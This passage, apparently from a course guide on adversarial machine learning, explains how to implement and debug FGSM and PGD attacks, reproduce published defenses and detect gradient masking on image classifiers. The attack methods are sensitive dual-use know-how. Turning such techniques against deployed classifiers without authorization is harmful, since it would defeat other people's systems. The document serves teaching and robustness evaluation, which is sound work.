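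A step that is too large instead makes the attack repeatedly overshoot adversarial pictures. If α is 2ε or more, every step sends each pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its range, and the attack never tries the values in between. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, compared PGD at various fixed step sizes with Auto-PGD, which halves the step size when the loss stops improving. PGD with fixed step sizes soon leveled off, while Auto-PGD kept improving. A student can get some of the same benefit by trying three or four step sizes and keeping the best result for each picture.

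Students can check whether an attack has converged by plotting the highest loss found so far against the number of steps. Pintor and colleagues treat an attack as not converged if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. Doubling the number of steps and checking that the model's accuracy under attack stays the same is simpler and works about as well for homework.

Restarts matter less than steps for many pictures. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were very similar, with no outliers. Twenty starts still lowered the accuracy in the table by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. These results are compatible because a slightly higher loss can change the label of a picture that the classifier barely gets right. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten starts. Twenty starts of 100 steps require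 2,000 gradients per picture, compared with one for FGSM, but students can avoid most of that work by restarting only on pictures the classifier still gets right.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the right label. When this probability is extremely close to 1, the gradient of the loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack step leaves the image unchanged. An alternative, the logit loss, uses the raw scores that the network computes before it turns them into probabilities. It subtracts the right label's score from the highest score of any wrong label, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

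The choice of loss hardly mattered for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy was 46.8% under 30 steps with a loss of this second kind and 45.8% under 20 steps with cross-entropy. But for defensive distillation, which produces extremely confident networks, accuracy fell from 95% to 1% when Pintor and colleagues switched from probabilities to raw scores. It is worth trying both losses, since doing so takes only one extra line of code.

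Finally, students have to choose between an untargeted and a targeted attack. The steps above describe an untargeted attack, which raises the loss for the right label. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, so step 4 subtracts α · sign(g) instead of adding it. Carlini and colleagues note that aiming at each wrong label in turn sometimes works better, although the untargeted attack is easier in principle because any wrong label will do. They explain that moving a picture away from one label isn't the same as moving it toward another. Trying every wrong label on CIFAR-10 takes nine attacks per picture, and the gain can be small. With 40 steps and one start, the digit classifier's accuracy was 92.7% under a targeted attack and 93.2% under an untargeted one.

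A targeted attack can fail to produce the chosen label and still fool the classifier. The University of Idaho's *Adversarial Machine Learning Homework Assignment 1* handles this well. Students try to make a classifier label pictures of churches as gas pumps, and they report both how many it still labels "church" and how many it labels "gas pump".

### Checks to pass before attacking a defense

Students should run these checks on an undefended classifier and on an adversarially trained one whose robustness others have carefully measured. Most of the checks come from the guide by Carlini and colleagues.

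The simplest check is to look at the pixel values in the altered pictures. The example code for *RobustBench* prints the largest change to any pixel, 0.03137 (8/255), and confirms that the pixel values run from 0 to 1. Students should also run the attack with ε = 0, which must give exactly the clean accuracy. If it doesn't, something other than the attack is changing the pictures or the model.

An unlimited budget should bring accuracy down to zero, because the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class. At ε = 0.5, accuracy should already be no better than guessing, because the attacker can turn every picture into the same gray square, and the classifier has to give them all the same label. On CIFAR-10, which has equally many pictures of each class, that label will be right about 10% of the time.

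For this check with ε = 1, it is better to start from the original picture, because a random start turns the picture into noise before the attack has taken a step, which can hide a mistake in the gradient. From the original picture, twenty steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by only 40/255, so the attack may fail just because it can't get far enough. Crossing the full range takes 128 steps of that size.

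Correct code can fail this check on a strong defense, so students should start with the undefended model. Pintor and colleagues ran unlimited attacks on six well-regarded robust classifiers, using ten pictures for each, and the attacks failed on at least two of the ten for each classifier. They concluded that the published evaluations of these classifiers were unreliable. That seems too strong if it means that a better attack would lower the reported accuracy. For one of the six, a 2019 model trained with extra unlabeled pictures, the best attack listed by RobustBench leaves an accuracy of 59.53%, the same as the standard AutoAttack suite.

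A larger budget or more steps should never make an attack less successful. Any change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so an attack that does worse at the larger budget must be searching badly. Carlini found this problem in DEEPSEC's results, where an attacker who could change each pixel of a digit by 0.6 succeeded less often than one limited to 0.2. The University of Idaho homework has students plot accuracy at seven budgets from 1/255 to 80/255. A curve like this makes the mistake easy to spot, because it should start at the clean accuracy and never rise as the budget grows.

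PGD should succeed more often than FGSM, and both should succeed more often than random noise. The comparison with noise is more useful for each image than on average. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. If one of them fools the classifier on an image where PGD failed, the student should find out why PGD missed it. If the code passes on both reference models but fails this check on a defense, the cause may be masked gradients, which a later section covers.

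The most informative check is to reproduce known results. The RobustBench leaderboard lists the models in the table below and their accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Students can load all of them except the one by Mądry and colleagues through the *RobustBench* package.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
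| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the "Robustness" code library | 87.03% | 49.25% |
| Adversarially trained with extra unlabeled pictures | 89.69% | 59.53% |

A student's PGD should reduce the undefended model's accuracy to zero or very close to it, and usually leave the other models slightly above their AutoAttack figures. With 100 steps of PGD, Pintor and colleagues got 0% on an undefended model and 48% on the "Robustness" model. The 48% is a little below the AutoAttack figure of 49.25%, but they used only 100 pictures, which gives a sampling error of about five points. In *RobustBench*'s example, which uses 50 pictures and has a sampling error of about seven points, PGD leaves the last model in the table at 58% and a shortened AutoAttack leaves it at 52%. With 1,000 pictures the sampling error falls to about 1.6 points, which is small enough for a student to notice most bugs.

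Testing on the undefended model won't reveal that an attack is too weak, because almost any attack breaks it. In UvA DLC Notebooks' *Tutorial 10*, from a deep learning course at the University of Amsterdam, FGSM raises the error rate of an ordinary photograph classifier from 19.10% to 93.56% by changing each pixel by about one brightness step. An attack with a quarter of its intended strength could still look perfect on that model. On the "Robustness" model, the same weakened attack would leave accuracy well above 49%. A result far below 49%, such as 30%, probably means the student has exceeded the budget, because many people have already attacked these models.

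Students can also compare their code with a library, but the library may be wrong too. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 attack implementations and found five programming errors. It scored each attack by how close it came, over a range of budgets, to the smallest successful changes that any of the attacks found. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. According to the paper, such gaps often come from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. The Idaho homework had recommended the same toolbox as the most comprehensive and reliable one available. The homework uses simpler attacks than Auto-PGD, but the toolbox's PGD was one of the four implementations that Pintor and colleagues found returning the last picture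 instead of the best.

### Common bugs and their symptoms

Most mistakes in these attacks don't crash the program. They produce a believable number, so it helps to know what each one looks like.

- The budget and the pixels use different scales. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the student sets ε to 8/255, the attack changes each pixel by about 3% of one brightness step, and accuracy barely moves. If the values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 8, accuracy drops to zero at once and the pictures turn into noise.

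- Normalization happens outside the model. Many programs subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation before the picture reaches the network. An attack on these normalized values needs a different ε. The Amsterdam tutorial correctly explains that its ε of 0.02 means about one brightness step, but a student who copies the function and enters 8/255 will change each pixel by about 1.8 steps instead of eight. The undefended model will still collapse, while the adversarially trained one will look much too robust. Clipping normalized values to the range from 0 to 1 causes a more obvious problem. In the tutorial they run from about −2.1 to 2.6, so clipping ruins the picture and accuracy falls even at ε = 0. The best fix is to make normalization the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on ordinary pixels.

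- The model is still in training mode. Dropout then switches off random parts of the network, and batch normalization adjusts each picture's values using the other pictures in the same batch. Accuracy changes from run to run, and a picture that fooled the classifier during the attack may not fool it afterward. Batch normalization also updates its stored averages, so clean accuracy may be different after the attack from what it was before. In PyTorch, calling `model.eval()` first prevents this. Plain FGSM makes no random choices, so it should give the same result every time on the same pictures. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM 16 times, its success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Carlini doesn't identify the cause, but a student who sees this much variation should look for one.

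- The loss has the wrong sign. The attack then makes the classifier more confident in the right label, and accuracy under attack rises above clean accuracy. Students often cause this by switching from an untargeted to a targeted attack and changing the label but not the sign, or the other way around. Printing the loss at each step shows the mistake immediately.

- Old gradients remain in memory. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the previous one unless the program clears it. The early gradients then keep influencing later steps, and PGD may do little better than FGSM.

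- The projection uses the wrong picture. Step 5 has to measure the change from the original x. If the code measures it from the previous z, the attack can drift a little further with every step. Accuracy on the adversarially trained model comes out far too low, and the largest pixel change exceeds ε.

- Saving the pictures changes them. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, while PGD produces values between those levels. Rounding can shift each pixel by up to half a level, which is enough to undo an attack that only just worked. Some programs drop the fraction instead of rounding, which darkens pixels by up to a full level. JPEG files change the picture much more, so students should save in a lossless format such as PNG. The symptom is an attack that works in memory and fails on some pictures after the program loads them again. If the assignment asks students to hand in image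 files, they should measure accuracy on the reloaded files.

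## Choosing a defense and reproducing its claim

Once a student's FGSM and PGD implementations pass their checks, the next step is to choose a defense to attack. Many published defenses are unsuitable because their code no longer runs or a single attack would take days. A teacher should check for these problems before the course starts, because a group that spends two weeks installing old software learns very little about attacks.

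### How many published defenses still run

The best count comes from *AutoAdvExBench*, which reused Google's self-study exercises in a benchmark for AI agents. To find as many working defenses as they could, Carlini and colleagues started with almost every paper posted over ten years to arXiv, a public archive of research papers, and narrowed the collection in steps.

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
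| Collect papers from arXiv | 612,495 |
| Keep those that a simple statistical filter links to adversarial machine learning | just over 10,000 |
| Keep those that a language model considers possible defenses | 1,652 |
| Keep clear cases of defenses that have public code and differ from one another | 211 |
| Keep those that run after a few hours of work | 46 |

Many of the 1,652 papers weren't defenses, because Carlini and colleagues chose to include irrelevant papers rather than miss a real defense. The next step also removed some usable code. Dozens of defenses are variants of adversarial training that train the network differently but look the same to an attacker, so only a few of them stayed on the list. The last step, which matters most to a teacher, was running the code. Of the 211 defenses with public code, 46 ran, or about 22%.

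Most of the failures involved old software. Some programs needed outdated libraries (the paper mentions TensorFlow 0.11, from 2016), and others came without instructions for installing them or training a new model. Carlini and colleagues say that they aren't calling these papers wrong, and that in many cases they couldn't set up a suitable Python environment. A student who can't get a defense's code to run can't conclude anything about its robustness either.

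A few hours is a short attempt, and a determined group might get some of the other 165 running. Even Carlini and colleagues needed help from several defenses' authors. The list of 46 is a good place for a course to start because somebody got each of those defenses running fairly recently. The teacher should still run the chosen defense on the course's computers and save the working environment for students to copy.

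### What to look for in a target

Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defenses that had each passed peer review at one of three leading conferences and that each illustrated a different idea. If they expected two defenses to fail in the same way, they took only one. They had the original code for all thirteen, either from a public page or on request. These criteria also work for a course, but it needs the trained weights, a claim that students can test and an attack that fits the available computing time as well.

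Athalye and colleagues give an example of a testable claim: 90% accuracy against an attacker with full access who may change each pixel value by up to 0.031. Testable claims that are hard to believe make good targets for beginners. One of the thirteen defenses filters digit images, and its paper claimed over 75% accuracy against an attacker who may rewrite any 55 pixels. Other researchers later found that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit.

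After picking a defense, teachers have to choose between its original code and a cleaned re-implementation. A re-implementation saves students time but takes work to write. Of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018, only four had complete public code. According to the evaluation guide by Carlini and colleagues, re-implementing the defenses took five times as long as evaluating them. A re-implementation may also contain mistakes that the published defense doesn't have.

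A good compromise is to write a shorter version of the code but keep the published weights. The teacher runs the original program once on a hundred pictures, saves the scores it gives each label, and checks that the shorter version produces the same scores. If the defense has no random steps, the two sets of scores should match almost exactly.

If a defense has a published break, the teacher knows roughly how far accuracy should fall and can give hints to a group that is stuck. But students can copy the attack, since both Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues released their code. Without a published break, students have no attack to copy, but if a group's attack fails, nobody can tell whether the defense is robust or the attack is weak. Most defenses have no published break. The guide estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defenses for every ten that proposed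 new ones, although one such paper often covers many defenses.

Teachers can get some of both advantages by altering a defense that somebody has already broken. Tramèr and colleagues end each of their case studies with exercises that do this. In one, the reader adds a broken detector to an adversarially trained classifier, and Tramèr and colleagues expect their original attack to fail against the combination. Students can learn from the published attack but can't just run it. The teacher should try attacking the altered version before assigning it, because it may be much harder to break than the original.

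The whole class can attack one defense, or each group can have its own. With one defense, the teacher has only one program to maintain and can compare groups directly. The class can also pool its results by counting a picture as broken if any group changed its label within the budget. If every group leaves accuracy at 30% but the groups fail on different pictures, the pooled figure might be 20%, so students can see that no group had found the worst case. With separate defenses, groups can't copy from each other and the class sees more kinds of failure, but some groups will get a much easier task. I expect most courses to do best with a shared first defense, followed by a choice from a short list that the teacher has already tested.

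At least one target should be a control, a defense that has held up against strong attacks, so that students can't assume every target breaks. Controls are easy to obtain because the *RobustBench* library downloads and loads a robust model in two lines of code. *RobustBench* describes two adversarially trained models, one by Mądry and colleagues and one called TRADES, as widely accepted defenses that have survived many thorough evaluations. So many people have attacked the Mądry model that the top two results on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard differed by only 0.03 percentage points in 2021.

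### Computing time

An attack's running time is roughly the number of images × restarts × steps × gradients per step × seconds per gradient. Ordinary PGD uses one gradient per step. Attacks on random or very noisy defenses may need hundreds or thousands per step, because they average many gradients to find a useful direction.

The k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) defense keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it with 100 steps and 20,000 gradients per step, or two million gradients for each picture. If a graphics card computes 5,000 gradients a second, 200 pictures take about 22 hours. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, uses 300 samples per step against k-WTA, which would take about 20 minutes for 200 pictures at the same speed. Even so, the tutorial attacks only five pictures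 and leaves the line that runs this attack switched off by default because it takes so long.

Some defenses are slow even without an attack. One version of ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, takes about a second per image on an ordinary processor. An attack with 200 steps that averages over 40 random deletions at each step would need more than two hours per image. Adversarial training for this version takes about ten years of processor time, and Tramèr and colleagues couldn't get trained weights for it, so they left it out.

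If a defense is slow to attack, that is a good reason to choose another, but Athalye and colleagues point out that taking ten seconds to attack instead of one doesn't make a defense more robust. Students can develop any attack on 50 images and save the full set for the final run.

### Reproducing the claim, step by step

Students should reproduce the published result before they try to break the defense. Otherwise, a low accuracy might mean only that they loaded the defense incorrectly. Athalye and colleagues discussed in their slides whether their own breaks were correct, and they first mentioned that they had reproduced the original claims against the original, weak attacks. The procedure has six steps.

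1. Write down the claim. This includes the dataset, the measure of distance, the budget, what the attacker knows, the clean accuracy, the robust accuracy and the attack that produced it. Students also need to note exactly which version of the defense the figure belongs to. Tramèr and colleagues give the claimed accuracy of adversarially trained k-WTA as 50.0%, while *RobustBench* gives 52.4% for k-WTA, possibly for a different version of the network.

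2. Load the released weights. Retraining the network produces a different model, which may be more or less robust. The file has to match the claim as well. The k-WTA weights in the SecML-Torch tutorial appear from the file name to be the adversarially trained version, so comparing them with the 13.1% claimed for the version without adversarial training would make no sense.

3. Match the clean accuracy. This takes minutes, and on the same test pictures a defense without random steps should come within about a tenth of a point of the published figure. For a detector, students also have to match the share of clean pictures it rejects. A randomized defense needs several runs. Tramèr and colleagues found one that misclassified unaltered pictures 5–10% of the time just because of its random draws.

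4. Run the authors' own attack with the authors' settings, even if it is obviously weak. The aim is to check that this is the defense they measured.

5. Match the robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues ran the original attack on two versions of ME-Net and got 35% and 50%, which agreed with the paper. If students use a random sample of the test pictures, they should allow for sampling error, as they did when checking their PGD.

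6. Save the environment, the list of pictures and the results, and only then start on a new attack. From here on, the defense shouldn't change.

Thermometer encoding, a scheme that recodes each pixel coarsely, shows the value of this procedure. The paper that introduced it claimed 80% accuracy when the scheme was combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the original attack, then got 30% with their own. Both tests used the same model and budget, so the 50-point difference must come from the attack.

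### When a number doesn't match

If the clean accuracy is wrong, students should fix that first. The usual causes are incorrect normalization, a network left in training mode or the wrong weights. One implementation in *AutoAdvExBench* has a clean accuracy of 8.9%, about what random guessing would achieve with ten classes. An attack on a model like that can't show anything, because the model already gets most unmodified inputs wrong.

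If the reproduced clean accuracy matches the paper's but the robust accuracy doesn't, the two robust accuracies may be calculated over different sets of pictures. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clean pictures correctly and 40 of those survive the attack. Its robust accuracy is 40%, but a paper that counts only the pictures the model first got right will report 50%. The paper on one defense that Athalye and colleagues broke had reported 32.8% on this second basis.

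Students should compare the attack itself next, and trust the code over the description. The text of the SecML-Torch tutorial says PGD runs for 50 steps, but the code runs 100. Research papers have the same problem. The paper on Mixup Inference, a defense that blends each picture with others before classifying it, describes its adaptive attack in two ways. The main text describes averaging several finished adversarial examples, and the appendix describes averaging gradients within a single attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code uses the first method, and they consider the second stronger. A student who followed the appendix would probably get a lower accuracy than the paper reports and might think they had set up the defense incorrectly.

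An attack in a defense's code may also differ from the standard attack of the same name. In the code for the detector Turning a Weakness into a Strength, Tramèr and colleagues found a version of PGD that doesn't take the sign of the gradient, so its steps become tiny whenever the classifier is confident. Students who replace it with their own PGD probably won't match the published figure.

If the student measures higher accuracy than the paper reports, the student's attack is probably weaker, perhaps because it uses fewer steps or a smaller budget. If the accuracy is lower, the student may have exceeded the budget, left out part of the defense or run a better attack than the paper's. Running both programs on the same ten pictures usually shows where they begin to differ.

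After that, students can reasonably write to the authors. Tramèr and colleagues contacted thirteen groups of authors, and twelve replied. Students may not get a reply, so the teacher should set a time limit, such as two days, and have a spare defense ready. A group that runs out of time can still attack the version it has, using its own measurements as the baseline. But its report has to give both the published figures and its own, and limit its conclusion to that version, because an unexplained mismatch doesn't show that the paper is wrong.

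### A suggested sequence of targets

The following sequence is a suggestion and doesn't come from an existing course. Every step uses CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of about 8/255, so students can reuse the same images and most of their code.

1. The first target is thermometer encoding without adversarial training, an input filter. Its authors claimed 50% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0%. The recoding step blocks gradients, so students learn that an attack can fail for lack of a gradient while adversarial examples still exist. The answer is easy to find online, so most of the marks should go to reproducing the claim and explaining the failure. Fast groups can move on to the adversarially trained version, which at 30% is less robust than adversarial training without the encoding.

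2. The second target is k-WTA with adversarial training, which changes the network's internal arithmetic. Here gradients exist but describe only a tiny region around each picture. *RobustBench* measured 18.5% with the standard AutoAttack suite and 7.4% after restarting one of its attacks 30 times, while Tramèr and colleagues got 0.16% with an attack designed for this defense. Students learn that a standard suite can find most of a problem and still overestimate robustness. They also have to plan their computing time.

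3. The third target is The Odds are Odd, a detector that adds random noise to a picture and rejects it if the label scores shift too much. The paper claimed that it detects 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues fooled the classifier every time without the detector noticing once. Students learn to fool the classifier and the detector with the same picture. They should use the version with one source of noise, because the version with ten runs the network thousands of times to classify a single picture.

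4. The last target is TRADES, as the control. Students should already have used other adversarially trained models to check their PGD, so this one is new to them. They learn to stop at a sensible point and to argue from their evidence that the remaining accuracy is probably real.

A control is less useful if students recognize it. The teacher can hand out the last two targets in random order, each with a one-page description and the claimed figures in place of the paper. The teacher can also put a harmless cleaning step in front of TRADES so that the defense looks like another input filter. Athalye and colleagues found that one such step, PixelDefend, added nothing to the robustness of an adversarially trained classifier. The teacher would have to test the combination first, because adding a second defense can make adversarial training worse, as thermometer encoding did.

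A short course can leave out k-WTA, which needs the most computing time, but should keep the control, even if students have only a few days for it.

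## Finding out whether gradients are masked

A student who has reproduced a defense's claim will often find that PGD does no better than the attack in the original paper. This may be because few adversarial examples remain, or because the defense masks its gradients, so that adversarial examples still exist but the gradients don't help an attacker find them. FGSM and PGD take their direction entirely from the gradient, so a defense that masks its gradients can stop both without being any more robust than an ordinary classifier. It is worth finding out which explanation is right before spending a week tuning PGD.

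### How a defense loses its gradients

Athalye and colleagues found three causes. One is shattered gradients, which occur when a step in the defense isn't differentiable or exceeds the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Thermometer encoding, for example, recodes pixels coarsely. With ten levels, it gives every brightness between 0.1 and 0.2 the same code. At a brightness of 0.13, a tiny change doesn't affect the code, so the gradient is zero. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still change the code by darkening the pixel to 0.099.

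Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices while they classify. Stochastic activation pruning sets some of the values inside the network to zero at random and scales up the rest, so a gradient from one run describes a slightly different network from the one that will classify the picture next time. The original evaluation used a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step of a longer attack and reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031. They also had to fix some exploding gradients, which occurred because the defense divided by numbers very close to zero.

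Very long computations can make gradients explode or vanish even without such a division. The gradient of a chain of steps is the product of their slopes. A hundred slopes of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred slopes of 1.5 multiply to about 4 × 10¹⁷. PixelDefend has this problem because it uses an image-generating network to replace each picture with a more probable one nearby before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy and dismissed attacks on the whole system, partly because the gradients would vanish. Athalye and colleagues skipped the replacement step when they computed gradients, and accuracy fell to 9%. The next section explains this kind of approximation (BPDA) and the averaging of random gradients (EOT).

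A network can also learn to mask its gradients without being designed to. If it trains on FGSM examples, the gradient near each picture may point in a useless direction, which stops FGSM but not better attacks. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against testing a defense only with the attack used to train it.

### Defensive distillation, step by step

Defensive distillation is a good case to work through by hand because simple arithmetic explains the masking. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that the defense cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the improvement to gradients smaller by a factor of 10³⁰, which a reader today would treat as a warning of masking.

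The defense changes the softmax, the last step of the network, which turns raw scores (logits) into probabilities. With raw scores z₁ to zₙ and a constant T called the temperature, the probability of label i is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T))

An ordinary network uses T = 1. Distillation works like this:

1. Train a first network on the labeled pictures at T = 100.
2. Run it on the training pictures at T = 100 and save its probabilities, such as 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
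3. Train a second network of the same size to reproduce these probabilities, again at T = 100.
4. Use the second network to classify new pictures, but at T = 1.

During training, the softmax divides every raw score by 100, so the network learns raw scores about 100 times larger to make up for it. The softmax no longer divides them by 100 at test time. To check that distillation makes the raw scores larger, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, added up their absolute values for each picture. The average total was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

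Suppose the right label's raw score is 1,000 higher than its only rival's. At T = 1, the rival's term in the softmax is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the right label's, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The smallest positive number that 32-bit floating point can store is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The right label then gets a probability of exactly 1 and the rival exactly 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each raw score is p − 1 for the right label and p for any other, so both are exactly zero. Multiplying these zeros by the slopes of the earlier layers makes the gradient at every pixel zero too. FGSM therefore returns the original picture, and PGD never leaves its random starting point. Any gap above about 104 has the same effect.

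The attacker can undo this by dividing the raw scores by 100 before the softmax. The gap is then 10, and the rival's term is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045. This is enough because the sign step ignores size and works with any nonzero number. Dividing every raw score by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so a picture that fools the rescaled network also fools the original one.

Carlini and Wagner used this change in a targeted attack on handwritten digits. The attack can change a few pixels completely instead of changing every pixel slightly. At T = 100, it produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of the images and changed about 36 pixels on average, while the unmodified attack succeeded on 0.45%. The division may not account for all of the increase, because they also took gradients of the probabilities instead of the raw scores and picked pixels by a different rule. On an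 ordinary network, the new attack succeeded 86% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the ordinary network because they had tuned the attack for distilled ones, but it isn't evidence that distillation helped.

In their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner write that dividing the raw scores fixes an older optimization attack, L-BFGS, but not FGSM. Papernot and McDaniel had already reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that the defense resists FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why it still does after the division. A student who tests the division with FGSM alone may therefore conclude that it doesn't work. PGD on the raw scores does work, as an earlier section showed, and Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded on every image. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), two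 of the defense's authors accepted that attackers could now evade it and proposed a variant.

Undefended networks can have the same problem. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to tell filled bubbles on a ballot from empty ones. The task is so easy that the networks became extremely confident. On two of them, all 500 filled test bubbles gave a gradient of exactly zero at the first step of PGD. One of these networks gave the 500 empty bubbles a wrong-label probability of about 10⁻²¹ on average, yet none of their gradients was zero, so a tiny probability doesn't stop the attack unless the computer rounds it to zero. A loss based on raw scores fixed the attack. It therefore makes sense to check the gradients of the undefended baseline as well, even though Mahmood and colleagues believe that every earlier known case of masking came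 from a defense.

### Warning signs and the reasons for them

Students have already run some of the following tests on reference models to look for bugs. If the same code passes a test on those models but fails it on the defense, masking is the likely cause. Most of the tests come from Athalye and colleagues, and the loss-plotting test comes from the guide by Carlini and colleagues.

The easiest test is to print the loss and the largest gradient entry at every step for a few pictures. The loss should mostly rise during an untargeted attack. On a distilled network, the loss and gradient both stay at zero. A flat loss with a nonzero gradient is harder to interpret, because the step size may be too small or the attack may already have reached the highest loss it can find. If the loss jumps up and down, the step size may be too large or the gradients may be noisy.

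A student can also check a gradient against the loss itself. Pick a random direction v and a small distance η, and compute

(L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η

This is the measured slope of the loss in that direction, and it should match the slope that the gradient predicts. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defense based on filters, reports this check for ten directions per picture. The two slopes mostly differed by 0.001 to 0.01, and the median length of the gradient was 1.67, so the gradients were neither wrong nor vanishing. But the check covers only points very close to the picture. With thermometer encoding and a small enough η, the predicted and measured slopes are both zero, so they match even though the gradient is useless.

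PGD should beat FGSM because it can correct its direction at each step. If FGSM does better, PGD is probably stuck. The loss may have a small bump close to the original image. PGD climbs the bump and can't leave it, while FGSM's single large step passes over it.

Random search is a weak attack that succeeds only where adversarial examples fill a fair share of the allowed region. A gradient-based attack should find them easily there, so if random noise fools the classifier on a picture where PGD failed, something is wrong with the gradients or the PGD attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random samples on about a hundred pictures, starting far from each picture and sampling only at smaller distances after each success. A class with little computing time can use the 10,000 samples per picture from the earlier checks.

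If an attack with an unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy to zero, it is missing adversarial examples that certainly exist. This can happen even when a defense is robust, as with the six well-regarded classifiers described earlier. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defenses that compress images, points out that a larger budget lets the attack change an image more but doesn't repair a masked gradient. So if accuracy collapses as the budget grows, the gradients probably work, and the robustness at small budgets is more likely to be real.

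A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should never do better. In the paper that introduced thermometer encoding, the white-box attack left the adversarially trained version with 80% accuracy, but examples transferred from another adversarially trained model left it with only 67%. Readers could have seen from these two numbers that the white-box attack was too weak.

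For this comparison, Carlini and colleagues suggest transferring adversarial examples from the same network without its defense, or from an adversarially trained one. They also suggest attacks that estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, and attacks that use only its final label. Some of these attacks need more than 100,000 queries per image, so students may have to limit them to a few images. It is best to compare the attacks image by image, because a white-box attack can succeed more often on average and still miss images that the black-box attack breaks. The usual reading does not apply to randomized defenses, because they disrupt most black-box attacks as well.

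If a black-box attack does worse than a white-box attack, that is only weak evidence against masking. In *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, transferred examples had almost no effect, while white-box attacks had a strong one. The paper reasonably takes this as a sign that the gradients were informative, but it didn't test any attack that queries the detector.

*Keep It Real* also contains a test that takes only a few lines of code. In one experiment, random noise replaced the gradient of a compression defense, and the attack did about as well as before. The real gradient was therefore no more useful to the attack than noise, and the paper attributes the defense's apparent robustness to masking. Students can try this test on any defense that processes the picture before classifying it.

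Once a test has failed, students can look for the cause by switching off parts of the defense. For a randomized defense, Carlini and colleagues advise fixing a single random choice and attacking that. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the main problem. If it succeeds, students can gradually restore the randomness and see when the success rate starts to fall. They can also remove a cleaning step or a detector and attack what remains.

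### Six automatic indicators

Pintor and colleagues automated checks like these. Their program monitors an attack as it runs and reports six kinds of failure, only some of which involve masking.

| Indicator | When it gives a warning | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | Approximate the faulty step |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within 0.001 of the picture | Average over many gradients |
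| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later picture that isn't one | Keep the best picture |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more steps or another step size |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the substitute model but not the defense | Include the whole defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

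The program checks the first two on ten pictures before the attack starts, because a full attack with useless gradients would waste computing time. It checks the next three after the attack, and the last one only if the attack is still failing for no apparent reason.

Pintor and colleagues tried this on defenses whose original tests they knew to be flawed. They also ran Auto-PGD with two losses. The table gives accuracy on 100 images under each attack.

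| Defense | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, raw-score loss | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

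Neither loss is reliable on its own. Cross-entropy is useless against distillation and works well against the detector, while the raw-score loss does the reverse. A student who runs a standard attack with one loss could get any of these results without knowing whether to trust it. The indicators help because they gave warnings for every original attack in the table. They still gave warnings for k-Winners-Take-All after the fixes, so its 9% is probably still too high.

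The indicators can't repair an attack by themselves. Choosing a new loss or including a detector in the attack requires understanding the defense, and Pintor and colleagues say these fixes are hard to automate.

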